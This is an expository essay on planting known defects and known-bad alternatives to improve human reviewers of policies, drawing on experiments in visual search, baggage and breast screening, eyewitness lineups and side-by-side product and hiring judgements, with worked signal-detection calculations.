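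For 50 of the students, every extra display contained a T, and the experimenters scattered these displays at random among the ordinary ones. This raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. The other 52 students got the extra displays in a single batch halfway through, and half of those displays contained a T.

Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when they also had extra ones, and the two arrangements worked about equally well. False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout. The students also searched for 3.0 seconds before answering "absent", up from 2.8.

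In that experiment, the planted target was identical to the real one. In the second experiment, 160 people looked for either a T or an O among Ls and Qs. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and the experimenters varied how many of the 50 planted targets were Ts rather than Os.

| Share of planted targets that were of a given kind | Improvement in finding that kind in ordinary displays (standard deviations) |
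|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

When all the planted targets were Ts, people became better at finding Ts but not Os, even though they were looking for both. They also spent longer on displays without a target, so one might have expected them to find more of both letters.

### Where people looked

Eye tracking in the third experiment helps to explain this. Thirty-two people searched displays of 24 letters, and one target made up 80% of the planted targets. Planting raised the overall detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. The share of targets that people never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, which accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The share that they looked at but didn't recognise did not change significantly.

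However, they looked at about the same number of letters before correctly answering "absent", an average of 16.8 of the 24 with planting and 16.5 without it. Planting changed the order in which they looked. People who had seen many planted Os looked at the Qs first, and people who had seen many planted Ts started with the Ls. This preference lasted for about the first twelve glances.

A reviewer who reads only part of a policy might benefit in the same way by starting with the clauses where planted faults have usually been. This would do little to help the reviewer find faults elsewhere, but in these experiments the preference did not make the target that was never planted significantly harder to find.

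The fourth experiment tested whether the feedback was necessary. Of its 81 participants, 38 got no feedback on the planted displays, so those displays looked like any others. Planting raised the detection rate for the commonly planted target from 70.5% to 78.9% across both groups, and the benefit did not differ significantly between the two groups. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by changing people's beliefs about how common a particular target is.

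With about forty people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of feedback. Feedback may also matter for targets that are seldom planted, because people improved on those only when they received feedback. People without feedback overlooked about 30% of the planted targets, and the targets they missed could not have changed their expectations.

The group with feedback found 75.1% of targets overall, compared with 68.0% for the group without it. Becker and colleagues suggest that feedback motivated the group that received it. However, these figures include the part of the session without planted displays, when neither group got feedback, so the groups may have differed from the start.

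### More detections or a lower threshold?

Becker and colleagues interpret the extra detections as better sensitivity, because false alarms did not increase. False alarms were too rare for them to calculate *d′*, though, and a lower threshold would have been hard to spot. In the fourth experiment, planting raised the overall detection rate from 68.7% to 74.4%. If this came purely from a lower threshold, the threshold fell by

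*z*(0.744) − *z*(0.687) = 0.66 − 0.49 = 0.17

A false alarm rate of 1% would then rise to about 1.5%. Each person saw 120 ordinary displays without a target, so the increase is less than one extra false alarm per person. The eye-tracking results are better evidence that planting did more than lower a threshold, because people found targets they would otherwise never have looked at.

Earlier experiments with harder images did produce more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes one that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007. People searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a weapon, and got no feedback. The researchers interspersed ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a weapon, and gave feedback during the bursts. People then missed weapons no more often in the 2% images than in the bursts, but they raised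 more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same.

Two later studies of professionals, one on cervical cancer screening and one on airport screening, found that bursts improved sensitivity as well as lowering the threshold. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that the airport screeners viewed several sets of images, and only the fourth had many banned objects. Their detection improved in that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the next, where banned objects were rare again. According to Chen and Howe, the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, which is a reason to scatter planted targets instead.

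Chen and Howe tested scattered targets, which they call catch trials, in a simulation of breast screening. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe asked whether the second reader's time would be better spent on planted images. In their alternative, only one person initially read each test image, and readers spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target and were followed by feedback. The extra images raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%.

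In Chen and Howe's first experiment, the target was a faint T on a noisy background. Catch trials produced more detections than double reading and probably more false alarms, but there was only weak evidence that they improved sensitivity. In the second experiment, the target was a blurred disc that resembled a tumour and was easy to confuse with the background. Detections rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

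These experiments were small, with 14 initial readers each, and most of the participants were students. They also compared catch trials with a second reader, rather than with a single reader who saw no planted images. The results suggest that planting images was no better a use of the second reader's time, but they don't show that it had no effect.

The difference between a T and a blurred disc probably matters for policy review. A careful look settles whether a letter is a T, so people who become more willing to answer "present" rarely report a T that isn't there. A policy is more like the noisy background, because many good policies contain a clumsy phrase that a suspicious reader could mistake for a fault.

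The formulas from the first section show what planting would do if it only moved the threshold. Suppose a manager with a *d′* of 2 reviews 1,000 real policies, 10 of which are defective. The manager can't tell planted policies from real ones, considers both kinds of error equally bad, and uses the ideal threshold for the mix of real and planted policies.

| Planted defective policies | Share of all policies that are defective | Real defects caught, out of 10 | Sound policies rejected, out of 990 |
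|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.6 | 18 |
| 980 | 50% | 8.4 | 157 |

The first 100 planted policies lead to about five needless rejections for each additional real defect the manager catches. The next 880 lead to about 37 needless rejections per additional defect caught, and nearly double the manager's reading. Planting a modest number of defects may therefore be worthwhile even when planting a large number is not. If the manager could be persuaded that a missed defect is much worse than a needless rejection, the threshold would fall without any planting.

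### Feedback about defects only

In the previous section, feedback made people more likely to miss rare targets, but in bursts and catch trials it accompanied an improvement. The results differ because of which items get feedback.

Caruso and colleagues estimated from 56 of the effects in their meta-analysis that feedback after every display increases the shift towards "absent" by about one standard deviation, although the confidence interval is wide (0.1 to 1.9). Summaries at the end of a block of displays had no reliable effect, but all the evidence for this came from one publication.

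Feedback on every display shows people how rare targets are. Caruso and colleagues argue that when only the bursts give feedback, people use the bursts to estimate how common targets are and apply that estimate to the ordinary displays. In Becker and colleagues' scattered version, every display with feedback contained a target.

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether single dots were blue while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. People became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue when they got feedback after every dot, but more willing when they got none. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed.

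Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are answering "blue" less often and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes instead of dots, people who started with feedback stayed reluctant to report the rare shape after the feedback stopped. Reviewers who have learned to expect sound work may be similarly slow to change.

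Knowing the base rate can also create such expectations. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) notes that people who know it miss rare targets even without feedback. The hospital's manager knows from experience that nearly every draft is fine.

Changing people's expectations without showing them extra targets seems mainly to lower their threshold for reporting one. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers falsely told participants that they had missed a target in 20% of the displays they had correctly judged empty. Participants then found more targets but also raised more false alarms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports the same result for false feedback about missed cancers in mammograms. Unlike a planted target, false feedback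 gives people no example of what to look for.

Planting can work without this kind of deception. Chen and Howe told participants that they had added targets to make targets more common, because a clinic couldn't hide this from its radiologists. The participants' thresholds still fell. A lower threshold makes sense because the next image is more likely to contain a target, but only as long as people can't tell the planted targets from the real ones.

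### Fake weapons that look fake

Airport screeners can sometimes tell that a threat has been planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 images with planted threats, taken from the airport's own machines. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, including 65% of those showing loose items in trays but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as placing a gun on top of a small purse.

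These screeners knew that every image contained a planted threat, and the researchers had trained them to look for flaws. When asked only whether the threat looked artificial in general, they said so for 14% of the images. In ordinary work they probably notice fewer fakes than the 34% suggests, although they may also respond to cues they couldn't describe.

A screener who learns to spot badly merged images can score well without getting better at finding weapons. Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the planted threats, and Riz à Porta and colleagues think such rates probably overstate how many real threats they would find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions miss rates of up to 95% among baggage screeners, though presumably from a very different test. The scores may still help compare screeners, since those who detect more planted threats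 also do better in a certification test.

Threats planted in bags tended to look more realistic when they were harder to recognise or partly covered by other objects. An organiser who plants only obvious defects may therefore make them easy both to find and to identify as fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest preparing whole images in advance and checking each one, but this works only where the screener can't see the actual bag. It should be easier with policies, because the reviewer sees only the document.

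### Which faults to plant

None of these experiments used written rules, so their lessons for policies are tentative. The clearest lesson is that planted faults should resemble the ones drafters make. If the hospital always plants an "or" where there should be an "and", the manager may learn to check every "or" and still overlook a missing clause about staff whose access the hospital has suspended. The organiser could plant that fault too, by deleting the clause from a draft.

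It is uncertain how closely planted targets must resemble real ones. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes an experiment in which volunteers practised finding knives in X-ray images. Their improvement did not carry over to knives of a different size. Chen and Howe describe a more hopeful result from 2007. When people were looking for any kind of tool, frequently showing them one tool helped them find another that was rare. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

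Becker and colleagues think a mixture of planted guns, knives and bombs might help screeners find weapons in general, but nobody has tested this. A similar mixture of faults might teach a manager to look for ways the wrong person could get access. But in one of the code-review experiments, pointing out a bug didn't help reviewers find a different type of bug.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends using a large library of planted threats that represents the full range of items screeners have to detect, and pooling plenty of data before judging any individual. Few organisations review enough policies to collect that much data on each manager, but a company that runs coding agents could do so with permission prompts. It would also have to make sure that approving a planted command had no effect, as Anthropic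 did by changing only the text of the prompt.

An organisation should also keep a separate record of real faults discovered later, especially of kinds it has never planted. If reviewers learn to find only the planted kinds, their detection rate for planted faults will rise while they continue to miss the others.

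## Police lineups: one suspect alone or among people known to be innocent

Police lineups, unlike airport screening, combine planted items with a choice. In a showup, an officer presents one suspect and asks the witness whether this is the culprit. In a lineup, the witness sees the suspect among fillers, people the police know to be innocent, and can pick one person or nobody. Showups are quick and need no fillers. More than 60% of US police agencies still use them, according to Mickes, Amendola and colleagues in *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (2026).

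A showup resembles yes/no review. The suspect corresponds to the draft, and identifying the suspect corresponds to approving it. An innocent suspect is therefore like a defective draft, which nobody should approve, and the culprit is like a sound one. The fillers in a lineup correspond to known-bad options, which are candidates with planted defects. A witness who picks a filler has made a mistake, but the police recognise it at once and don't arrest anyone.

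Suppose a witness remembers nothing useful but will pick someone anyway. In a showup, where police present the suspect alone, this witness accuses an innocent suspect every time. In a fair six-person lineup, where the suspect doesn't stand out, the witness picks the suspect one time in six and otherwise picks a filler, someone known to be innocent.

The same arithmetic applies to the hospital's manager. A manager who signs whatever arrives approves every defective draft. If each draft arrives with five known-bad versions and the manager picks at random, the hospital adopts the draft one time in six. If two such managers choose separately and the hospital adopts a draft only when both pick it, the chance falls to one in 36. These managers would pick sound drafts just as rarely, so the hospital would have to resubmit many good drafts.

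With known-bad options, the hospital can also estimate how many approvals came from random picking. Suppose managers make 1,000 choices in a year, each among one real draft and five known-bad versions, and they pick a known-bad version 250 times. If all 250 came from random picking, there were about 250 × 6/5 = 300 random picks, and about 50 of them were of the real draft. The hospital can't tell which 50 of the 750 approvals these were, but it couldn't even estimate the number from a record of yes/no approvals. The hospital would have to shuffle the versions to guard against position bias. The estimate is rough, because a manager who reads all six versions can still choose a bad one.

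### Siphoning and its limits

Siphoning is the drawing of mistaken choices onto fillers or known-bad options, where they do no harm. In 2016 Colloff, Wade and Strange measured it on a large scale. They showed 8,925 people a video of a crime whose culprit had a distinctive mark, such as a scar or a bruised eye, and then a six-person lineup. In the fair lineups, they either gave all six faces the mark or hid that part of every face. In the unfair ones, only the suspect had it. Menne, Winter and colleagues (2022), in *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model*, reanalysed this experiment and several others, and their counts give these percentages:

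| | Fair lineups | Unfair lineups |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit absent: picked anyone | 54% | 57% |
| Culprit absent: picked the innocent suspect | 9% | 36% |
| Culprit present: picked the culprit | 29% | 57% |

The 9% for fair lineups is one sixth of all picks, because those lineups had no designated innocent suspect. When the culprit was absent, people were about as likely to pick someone from a fair lineup as from an unfair one. Most of their picks were fillers in the fair lineups and the innocent suspect in the unfair ones. But plausible fillers also drew people away from the culprit, whom they picked about half as often as in unfair lineups.

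False identifications fell by three quarters and correct ones by only half, which looks like an improvement. However, a witness who simply demands a stronger match before picking anyone can produce a similar pattern. Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, used signal detection theory to work out what fillers do on their own. Let *x* now measure how well a face matches the witness's memory, with a mean of 0 for innocent people and *d′* for the culprit. The witness finds the best match among *N* faces and picks it if its *x* is above *k*. Then

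false identification rate = (1 − Φ(*k*)ᴺ)/*N*

correct identification rate = ∫ φ(*x* − *d′*) Φ(*x*)ᴺ⁻¹ d*x*, over all *x* above *k*

One of their examples has a *d′* of 1.5 and a threshold of 1. The formulas give 69% correct identifications and 16% false ones in a showup, compared with 56% and 11% in a six-person lineup. The fillers remove about a third of the false identifications and a fifth of the correct ones. But a showup witness who raised the threshold to 1.24 would also falsely identify 11% of innocent suspects, and would still identify 60% of culprits. In Rotello and Chen's simulations, showups and lineups were almost equally good at separating guilty from innocent suspects whenever *d′* was the same.

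In this model, adding fillers has much the same effect as making the witness stricter. That can still help reviews, because an organiser can add known-bad options more easily than they can change a lenient manager's standards.

### Does comparing faces help?

Many experiments have found a larger advantage for lineups than this model allows, and psychologists disagree about why. Gary Wells, Andrew Smith and Laura Smalarz argue that fillers don't make witnesses any better at telling the guilty from the innocent. Fillers draw mistaken picks away from the suspect, and they draw more picks away from an innocent suspect than from the culprit, who matches the witness's memory better. *Fair Lineups Improve Outside Observers' Discriminability, Not Eyewitnesses' Discriminability* argues that good fillers help outsiders who know which people are fillers. An organiser who has planted known-bad options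 is in the same position as those outsiders.

Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of fillers on lineup performance*, tested this explanation by simulating witnesses, each with an imperfect memory of 100 features of a culprit. Fillers could give lineups an advantage, but a smaller one than in the experiments. The simulation came closer to the experiments when the witnesses' thresholds varied at random, because this variation hurt performance more in showups than in lineups. The fillers contributed nothing extra.

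In 2014 John Wixted and Laura Mickes proposed a different explanation, diagnostic feature detection. Police choose fillers who fit the witness's description. If the witness described a man with a beard, everyone in the lineup has one, so the beard can't show who is guilty. A witness who sees the six faces together can notice this and rely on features that differ, such as the eyes. At a showup, the witness may take the suspect's beard as evidence of guilt.

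The values that Carlson, Jones and colleagues (2019) use in *Lineup fairness* show how much this could matter. Suppose a witness judges three features of a face. For the culprit, each feature produces a match with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.5. An innocent suspect has two of the same features, which produce equally good matches, and a third that has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Sensitivity is the difference between the mean totals, divided by the square root of the average variance. A witness who adds up all three features has a sensitivity of

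(3 − 2)/√((4.5 + 4)/2) = 0.49

A witness who ignores the two shared features has a sensitivity of

(1 − 0)/√((1.5 + 1)/2) = 0.89

The shared features add noise to the total without helping to tell the two people apart, so ignoring them nearly doubles sensitivity. A manager with six versions of a rule might benefit similarly from skipping the shared wording and studying the conditions that differ.

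### Faces that nobody can pick

Colloff and Wixted (2019), in *Why are lineups better than showups?*, designed a procedure to separate the two explanations. People saw the suspect's face in a red border, next to five similar faces, and answered only whether the suspect was the culprit. They could compare the faces, but they couldn't make the harmless mistake of picking a filler, someone known to be innocent.

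In the first experiment, with 1,041 students, the extra faces made no difference overall. For one of the two staged crimes, the innocent suspect turned out to resemble the culprit too closely. When people in another study saw the same six faces as an ordinary lineup, 45% of those who picked someone picked this suspect. For the other crime, the extra faces helped people who answered "yes".

The second experiment, with 1,003 students, used a fairer set of faces. The extra faces now slightly improved "yes" answers across both crimes. The fitted sensitivity was 1.54 with them and 1.45 without, equivalent to about 86% and 85% correct in a two-way choice. When the researchers also accounted for how confident people were in their "no" answers, the difference was no longer significant. In the third experiment, with 1,642 students, both the extra faces and an ordinary lineup improved on a plain showup.

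These results support diagnostic feature detection, which Wixted helped propose, but they don't completely rule out siphoning. *Thinking outside the red box* (2024) questions whether the procedure separates the two explanations. A person might privately decide that one of the other five faces is a better match and so answer "no" about the suspect. The fillers would then have siphoned off a mistaken choice even though nobody picked them.

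Lineups that show the faces one at a time provide another test, because they contain just as many fillers but make comparison harder. In *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, Wixted and Mickes (2025) analysed a large laboratory experiment and found a sensitivity of 1.96 when people saw all the faces together and 1.69 when they saw them in turn. For real Houston police lineups, the estimates were 2.93 and 2.03. The Houston figures depend on a statistical model, since nobody knows for certain which suspects were guilty. Both comparisons suggest that seeing the faces together helps, though some other experiments have found no difference.

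### A study without a lineup advantage

Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship*, found no significant difference in sensitivity between showups and lineups in any of three experiments, with 136, 93 and 175 people. Each person studied 36 faces, one at a time, and took a test a minute or two after each. In the third experiment, some of the studied faces were blurry or grainy. Combining all three levels of picture quality gives these results:

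| | Showups | Six-person lineups |
|---|---|---|
| Target present: picked the target | 65% | 42% |
| Target absent: picked the innocent suspect | 22% | 9% |
| Target absent: picked anyone | 22% | 39% |

Applying the usual formula for *d′* to the first two rows gives about 1.15 for both procedures. The fillers still protected the innocent suspect. When the target was absent, people picked someone from a lineup more often than they said "yes" in a showup, but they picked the innocent suspect less than half as often. Lineups also produced far fewer correct identifications.

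Carlson and colleagues note that experiments that test each person many times often fail to find a lineup advantage. Participants in these experiments knew that a test would follow every face, whereas a witness to a crime usually sees the person once, unexpectedly, and waits much longer before trying to identify them. A manager who reviews drafts all day may be more like the participants than the witness.

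In *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* (2026), Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues tracked the eyes of 100 students. Each student studied twelve faces, then tried to find each one in a six-person lineup. In most of the lineups, the researchers had copied the target's eyes, nose or mouth onto all the fillers. Diagnostic feature detection theory suggests that people would look less at the copied feature once they noticed that everyone had it. But the students looked at it about as much as at edited features in the control lineups, and how much they looked at it didn't predict whether they chose correctly.

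The students were nevertheless more accurate when the faces shared a feature. Pennekamp and colleagues suggest that the copied feature may have looked most natural on the target's own face. People may also discount shared features without looking away from them, so the study counts against only one version of the theory. Every lineup contained the target and everyone had to choose a face, so the study did not test whether shared features would help people reject a lineup without the target.

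The evidence for siphoning is therefore much stronger than the evidence that comparing faces improves sensitivity. An organisation that adds known-bad options can expect them to draw away careless choices, but it should test whether they help managers see faults. It could start by adapting the red-border procedure, showing managers the real draft next to several versions labelled as defective and asking them to approve or reject only the real draft.

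### When the culprit isn't there

If the police have arrested the wrong person, the culprit is not in the lineup and the witness should pick no one. Witnesses often pick the best match anyway. In the laboratory experiment that Wixted and Mickes analysed, 560 of 1,383 people (40%) picked someone from a lineup without the culprit, although they knew that the culprit might be absent. Of the 348 real witnesses in Houston, 104 (30%) picked a filler, a person known to be innocent. About 65% of the Houston suspects were innocent by the statistical model's estimate, so most lineups may not include the culprit.

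People with a poorer memory of the culprit tend to pick someone from a lineup more often. In one of the experiments that Menne and colleagues reanalysed, 25% of people who had seen a clear video picked someone when the culprit was absent, compared with 53% of those who had seen a degraded one. A reviewer who has only a vague idea of what a policy is for may likewise be more willing to choose the version that seems best.

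A warning or a visible way to reject the lineup can reduce these mistakes considerably. The table compares four pairs of groups from experiments in the same reanalysis. The reanalysis reconstructed some of the counts from percentages.

| Participants and procedure | Picked someone when the culprit was absent | Picked the culprit when present |
|---|---|---|
| Students, led to expect the culprit, no obvious way to reject | 17 of 22 (77%) | 21 of 28 (75%) |
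| Students, told the culprit might be absent, with a reject option | 9 of 27 (33%) | 19 of 23 (83%) |
| Other students, told only to identify the culprit | 151 of 166 (91%) | 68 of 166 (41%) |
| Other students, told the culprit might be absent | 116 of 166 (70%) | 60 of 167 (36%) |
| Children, told to say so if the culprit was absent | 38 of 54 (70%) | 36 of 53 (68%) |
| Children, told to point to a silhouette instead | 8 of 49 (16%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
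| Older adults, no practice | 43 of 50 (86%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Older adults, after a practice lineup | 14 of 50 (28%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |

With the warning alone, 70% of the second group of students still picked someone. Adding that clearing an innocent person matters just as much made no further difference (72%). The silhouette worked much better for the children, even though the children without it had also heard that the culprit might be absent, and they could reject the lineup by speaking up. Without the silhouette, 25 of the 38 children who picked someone chose the innocent suspect, whom the researchers had selected for looking most like the culprit.

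Menne and colleagues separate two reasons for rejecting such a lineup. Let *a* be the chance that a witness recognises that the culprit is absent, and *g* the chance that an unsure witness picks someone anyway. In a fair lineup,

share who pick someone when the culprit is absent = (1 − *a*) × *g*

In five of the six experiments that gave people no special help with rejecting the lineup, the estimate of *a* was between 0 and 4%. The sixth was too small to give a useful estimate. People who rejected the lineup had mostly just declined to guess. The silhouette and the practice lineup both raised *a* significantly without reducing correct identifications.

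In review, the option to reject every candidate should look like a normal answer. A "none of these" card, placed among the candidates and the same size as them, may work better than a small link underneath. But people may still avoid it. In the Dates problem, 32 of 50 people chose a faulty pattern even though "none" was available. A manager who rejects every draft will also usually have to give reasons, whereas a witness who points to a silhouette does not.

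Asking people how sure they are can help distinguish correct picks from mistaken ones. In the laboratory experiment, 52 (9%) of the 560 people who picked someone from a lineup without the culprit were highly confident, compared with 414 (46%) of the 895 who correctly picked the culprit. If the police had acted only on highly confident picks, they would have ignored most of the mistakes but also more than half of the correct identifications. A required level of confidence is another threshold, and raising it excludes more correct identifications along with more mistakes.

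Mickes and colleagues tested whether witnesses' confidence is also informative in live showups. At a science festival, 229 visitors watched an actor for ten seconds and later saw either the same actor or a similar one. Quick and confident identifications were more likely to be right, and confident rejections suggested that the second actor was a different person. In 153 real cases, witnesses' confidence was also higher when the evidence against the suspect was stronger. Confidence has usually been a weaker guide to accuracy in showups than in lineups, but asking for it takes little effort and requires no fillers.

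### Lineups with only fillers

In the 1980s, Wells proposed screening witnesses with a blank lineup, which contains only fillers. The witness sees it first, believing it is real. A witness who picks someone is certainly wrong and has shown a willingness to choose when every choice is wrong. Wells found that witnesses who rejected the blank lineup made fewer mistakes in the real lineup.

The older adults' practice lineup was a gentler version of this idea. The researchers showed people six famous women and asked them to point out Queen Elizabeth II, who wasn't in the lineup. Everyone correctly said she wasn't there, so the practice couldn't screen anyone out, but it showed people that they could reject a lineup.

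A true blank lineup would exclude about 40% of witnesses if they behaved like the people in the laboratory experiment. Some of those excluded would have recognised the culprit in the next lineup. If failing the blank lineup had nothing to do with memory, the police would lose about 40% of correct identifications. The loss should be smaller in practice, because people with poorer memories are more likely to fail.

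For policy review, a blank set would contain only versions known to be bad and an option to accept none of them. Its advantage over a set with a real draft is that the organiser would know "none" was the right answer without having to know whether any draft was sound. An organisation could occasionally use blank sets to measure how often managers pick the least bad version. If managers learned that blank sets were common, they would probably become more willing to reject everything, including sets with a sound draft, much as screeners become more willing to report weapons when airports plant more of them.

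### How similar should known-bad options be?

Fillers who look nothing like the culprit don't protect an innocent suspect, as the unfair lineups with only one scarred face showed. In Wetmore and colleagues' simulations, adding more poorly matched fillers made no difference to accuracy. Even in fair lineups, going from two fillers to eleven brought no further improvement in telling guilty suspects from innocent ones.

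Fillers can also be too similar. Carlson and colleagues (2019) showed 100 students computer-generated faces and then lineups in which the faces differed in one, two or three features. Accuracy was worst when only one feature differed. In a second experiment, witnesses were more accurate when fillers were chosen to fit the description of the culprit than when they were chosen to look like the suspect, possibly because those chosen to look like the suspect did so too closely.

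For a policy, the equivalent of the people known to be innocent would be versions known to be bad, which meet the general terms of the request but fail on something important. Copying the draft and changing one word produces versions that are more alike than those written separately. Separately written versions would need editing to a common format so that managers don't simply choose the most fluent.

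Small changes to copies can also reveal which version is the original. Suppose an organiser makes five copies of a draft and damages a different clause in each. Every clause then has its original wording in at least five of the six versions. A manager can find the real draft by looking for the version that never differs from the majority, without thinking about what any clause means. Pennekamp and colleagues mention that witnesses might similarly infer which face the others in a lineup were built around. Putting the same damage into several versions would make this shortcut less reliable.

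Researchers check the fairness of a lineup by giving a description of the culprit to people who never saw the crime and asking them to pick the person who fits it best. If the suspect stands out, most of them will pick the suspect. In Colloff and Wixted's six-person lineups, the picks were spread about as widely as they would be over four equally plausible people. An organiser could run the same check by showing reviewers the six versions for only a few seconds. If they mostly choose the real draft, they can identify it by something superficial, and careless managers will approve it far more often than one time in six.

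### A memory and a purpose

A witness compares each face with a memory, which nobody else can inspect and which studying the lineup longer won't improve. A reviewer compares a policy with its purpose, so the hospital's manager can reread the request, ask the drafter what a clause is for, or work out whether the rule admits the cook on the lunch shift. If there is time to do this, a manager who can't decide between six versions doesn't have to guess.

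Shared features also matter more in a set of policies than in a lineup. Police choose fillers who fit the description, so a witness can't use the features everyone shares to judge who is guilty. But the wording that six policies share may contain the worst fault. If all six let in staff whose access the hospital has suspended, a manager who has learned to concentrate on the differences will miss that fault. According to the theory of diagnostic feature detection, witnesses should concentrate on differences, but the same habit could make a reviewer worse at finding faults.

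In a lineup with a single suspect, at most one person is the culprit, and a filler, who is known to be innocent, can never be the right answer. When a hospital asks managers to choose among policies, though, several may be acceptable, or none, and a version with a planted defect may still be better than the real draft. If careful managers keep choosing a known-bad version, they may have found a worse fault in the real draft, so the hospital should ask why they rejected it before counting their choices as errors.

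## Products, job candidates and essays: judging alone or side by side

Judging a policy is more like judging a product than picking a face from a police lineup, because it requires weighing good features against bad ones. Experiments on shoppers and employers suggest that people weigh features differently when they see one option alone than when they see two side by side.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were looking for a second-hand music dictionary and had $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and others saw only one. The website Read the Sequences gives the average prices they offered:

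| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen side by side | $19 | $27 |

The $4 gap between the two groups of students who saw only one dictionary could be due to chance, but the reversal as a whole was highly significant.

Hsee explains the reversal by evaluability, which is how easily a person can tell whether a feature is good without a comparison. Everybody knows that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number hardly affects the price until they see another to compare it with.

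In a second experiment, Hsee tested this with job candidates by asking 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer. One candidate had excellent grades and had written 10 programs in the language the job required, while the other had mediocre grades and had written 70. The students said they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than the number of programs. Those who saw only one candidate offered more to the one with better grades. Those who saw both offered slightly more to the one with more experience, though that difference was not statistically significant by itself.

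Evaluability is a reason to expect comparison to help some reviewers. Suppose a hospital's rule gives 400 people access to each patient's record. A manager who sees only this rule may not know whether 400 is a lot, but it looks like a lot next to a rule that gives 40 people access.

### Flaws can lose weight

Students who compared the dictionaries cared less about the torn cover, which was sensible because a music student needs entries more than a clean cover. Caring less about a flaw is less clearly sensible in an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, which Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) repeats. One candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction. Another would create 1,000 jobs and has no convictions. People tend to rate the second candidate higher when they judge each one alone, and the first higher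 when they compare the two.

Hsee (1998) found the same pattern with crockery. People who saw only one set valued 24 intact pieces more than a set of 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, although the larger set included all 24. People who saw both sets preferred the larger. *“Less Is Better” in Separate Evaluations Versus “More Is Better”* (2023) describes a mostly successful replication. Willemsen and Keren also found that negative features have more influence when people judge options one at a time.

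This is a problem for the proposed remedy, because a reviewer's job is to notice negative features. Suppose one policy saves nurses an hour a day but lets the cook open patients' records, and another is slow but safe. A manager who saw only the first policy might reject it because of the cook's access, but may accept that access for the time saved when comparing the two. However, Hsee told the students about the torn cover, while a reviewer has to find the fault first. These experiments don't test whether comparison helps with that.

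### Hiring one person or choosing between two

An irrelevant feature can also influence people who judge one option at a time. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012) tested this with 554 American students who played employers. The candidates were other students who had done two rounds of a task, either adding numbers or finding words in a grid. Employers saw a candidate's gender and first-round score, and earned $1 for each correct answer their chosen candidate gave in the second round. They could also decline the candidates on offer and receive someone at random from the pool, which served as a none-acceptable option.

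The people on offer had scored either 10 or 9, and every employer knew that the pool's average was 10. First-round scores predicted second-round scores, but gender didn't. Some employers saw one person and others saw a man and a woman with different scores. These were the results for the arithmetic task when the woman had the better score:

| | Chose the man who scored 9 | Chose the woman who scored 10 |
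|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | 65% | 44% |
| Judged side by side | 3% | 57% |

Across both tasks, about 51% of employers who judged one below-average person alone chose that person, compared with about 8% of those who judged people side by side. Some decrease was likely because the second group had more options. Random picking would have lowered the share from 50% to 33%.

We can use these figures to test an assumption of the model in the first section, that an item makes the same impression beside another item as it does alone. If it did, the separate judgements would predict how often the woman wins among employers who picked one of the two:

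share choosing the woman = Φ((*z*(0.44) − *z*(0.65))/√2) = Φ(−0.38) = 35%

In fact she won 95% of the time (57 of 60). Comparing the two people therefore did more than remove a threshold. Employers gave the score more weight, and gender no longer made a noticeable difference.

Evaluability can't fully explain this, because even employers who saw one person knew that the average was 10. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that comparison prompts people to reason more carefully, or that a woman who outscores a man in arithmetic gives employers evidence against the stereotype. In another version, employers saw a person's second-round score, on which the employers' pay depended, and chose men and women about equally often. The original preference therefore probably came from false expectations rather than a dislike of hiring women for arithmetic.

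This experiment is the most encouraging one in this group for review. A manager who trusts a draft because a respected colleague wrote it is relying on something that may be a poor guide to the draft's quality. Seeing a better draft by someone less respected might shift the manager's attention to the content. But the employers had a score to look at, which people reviewing a policy rarely have.

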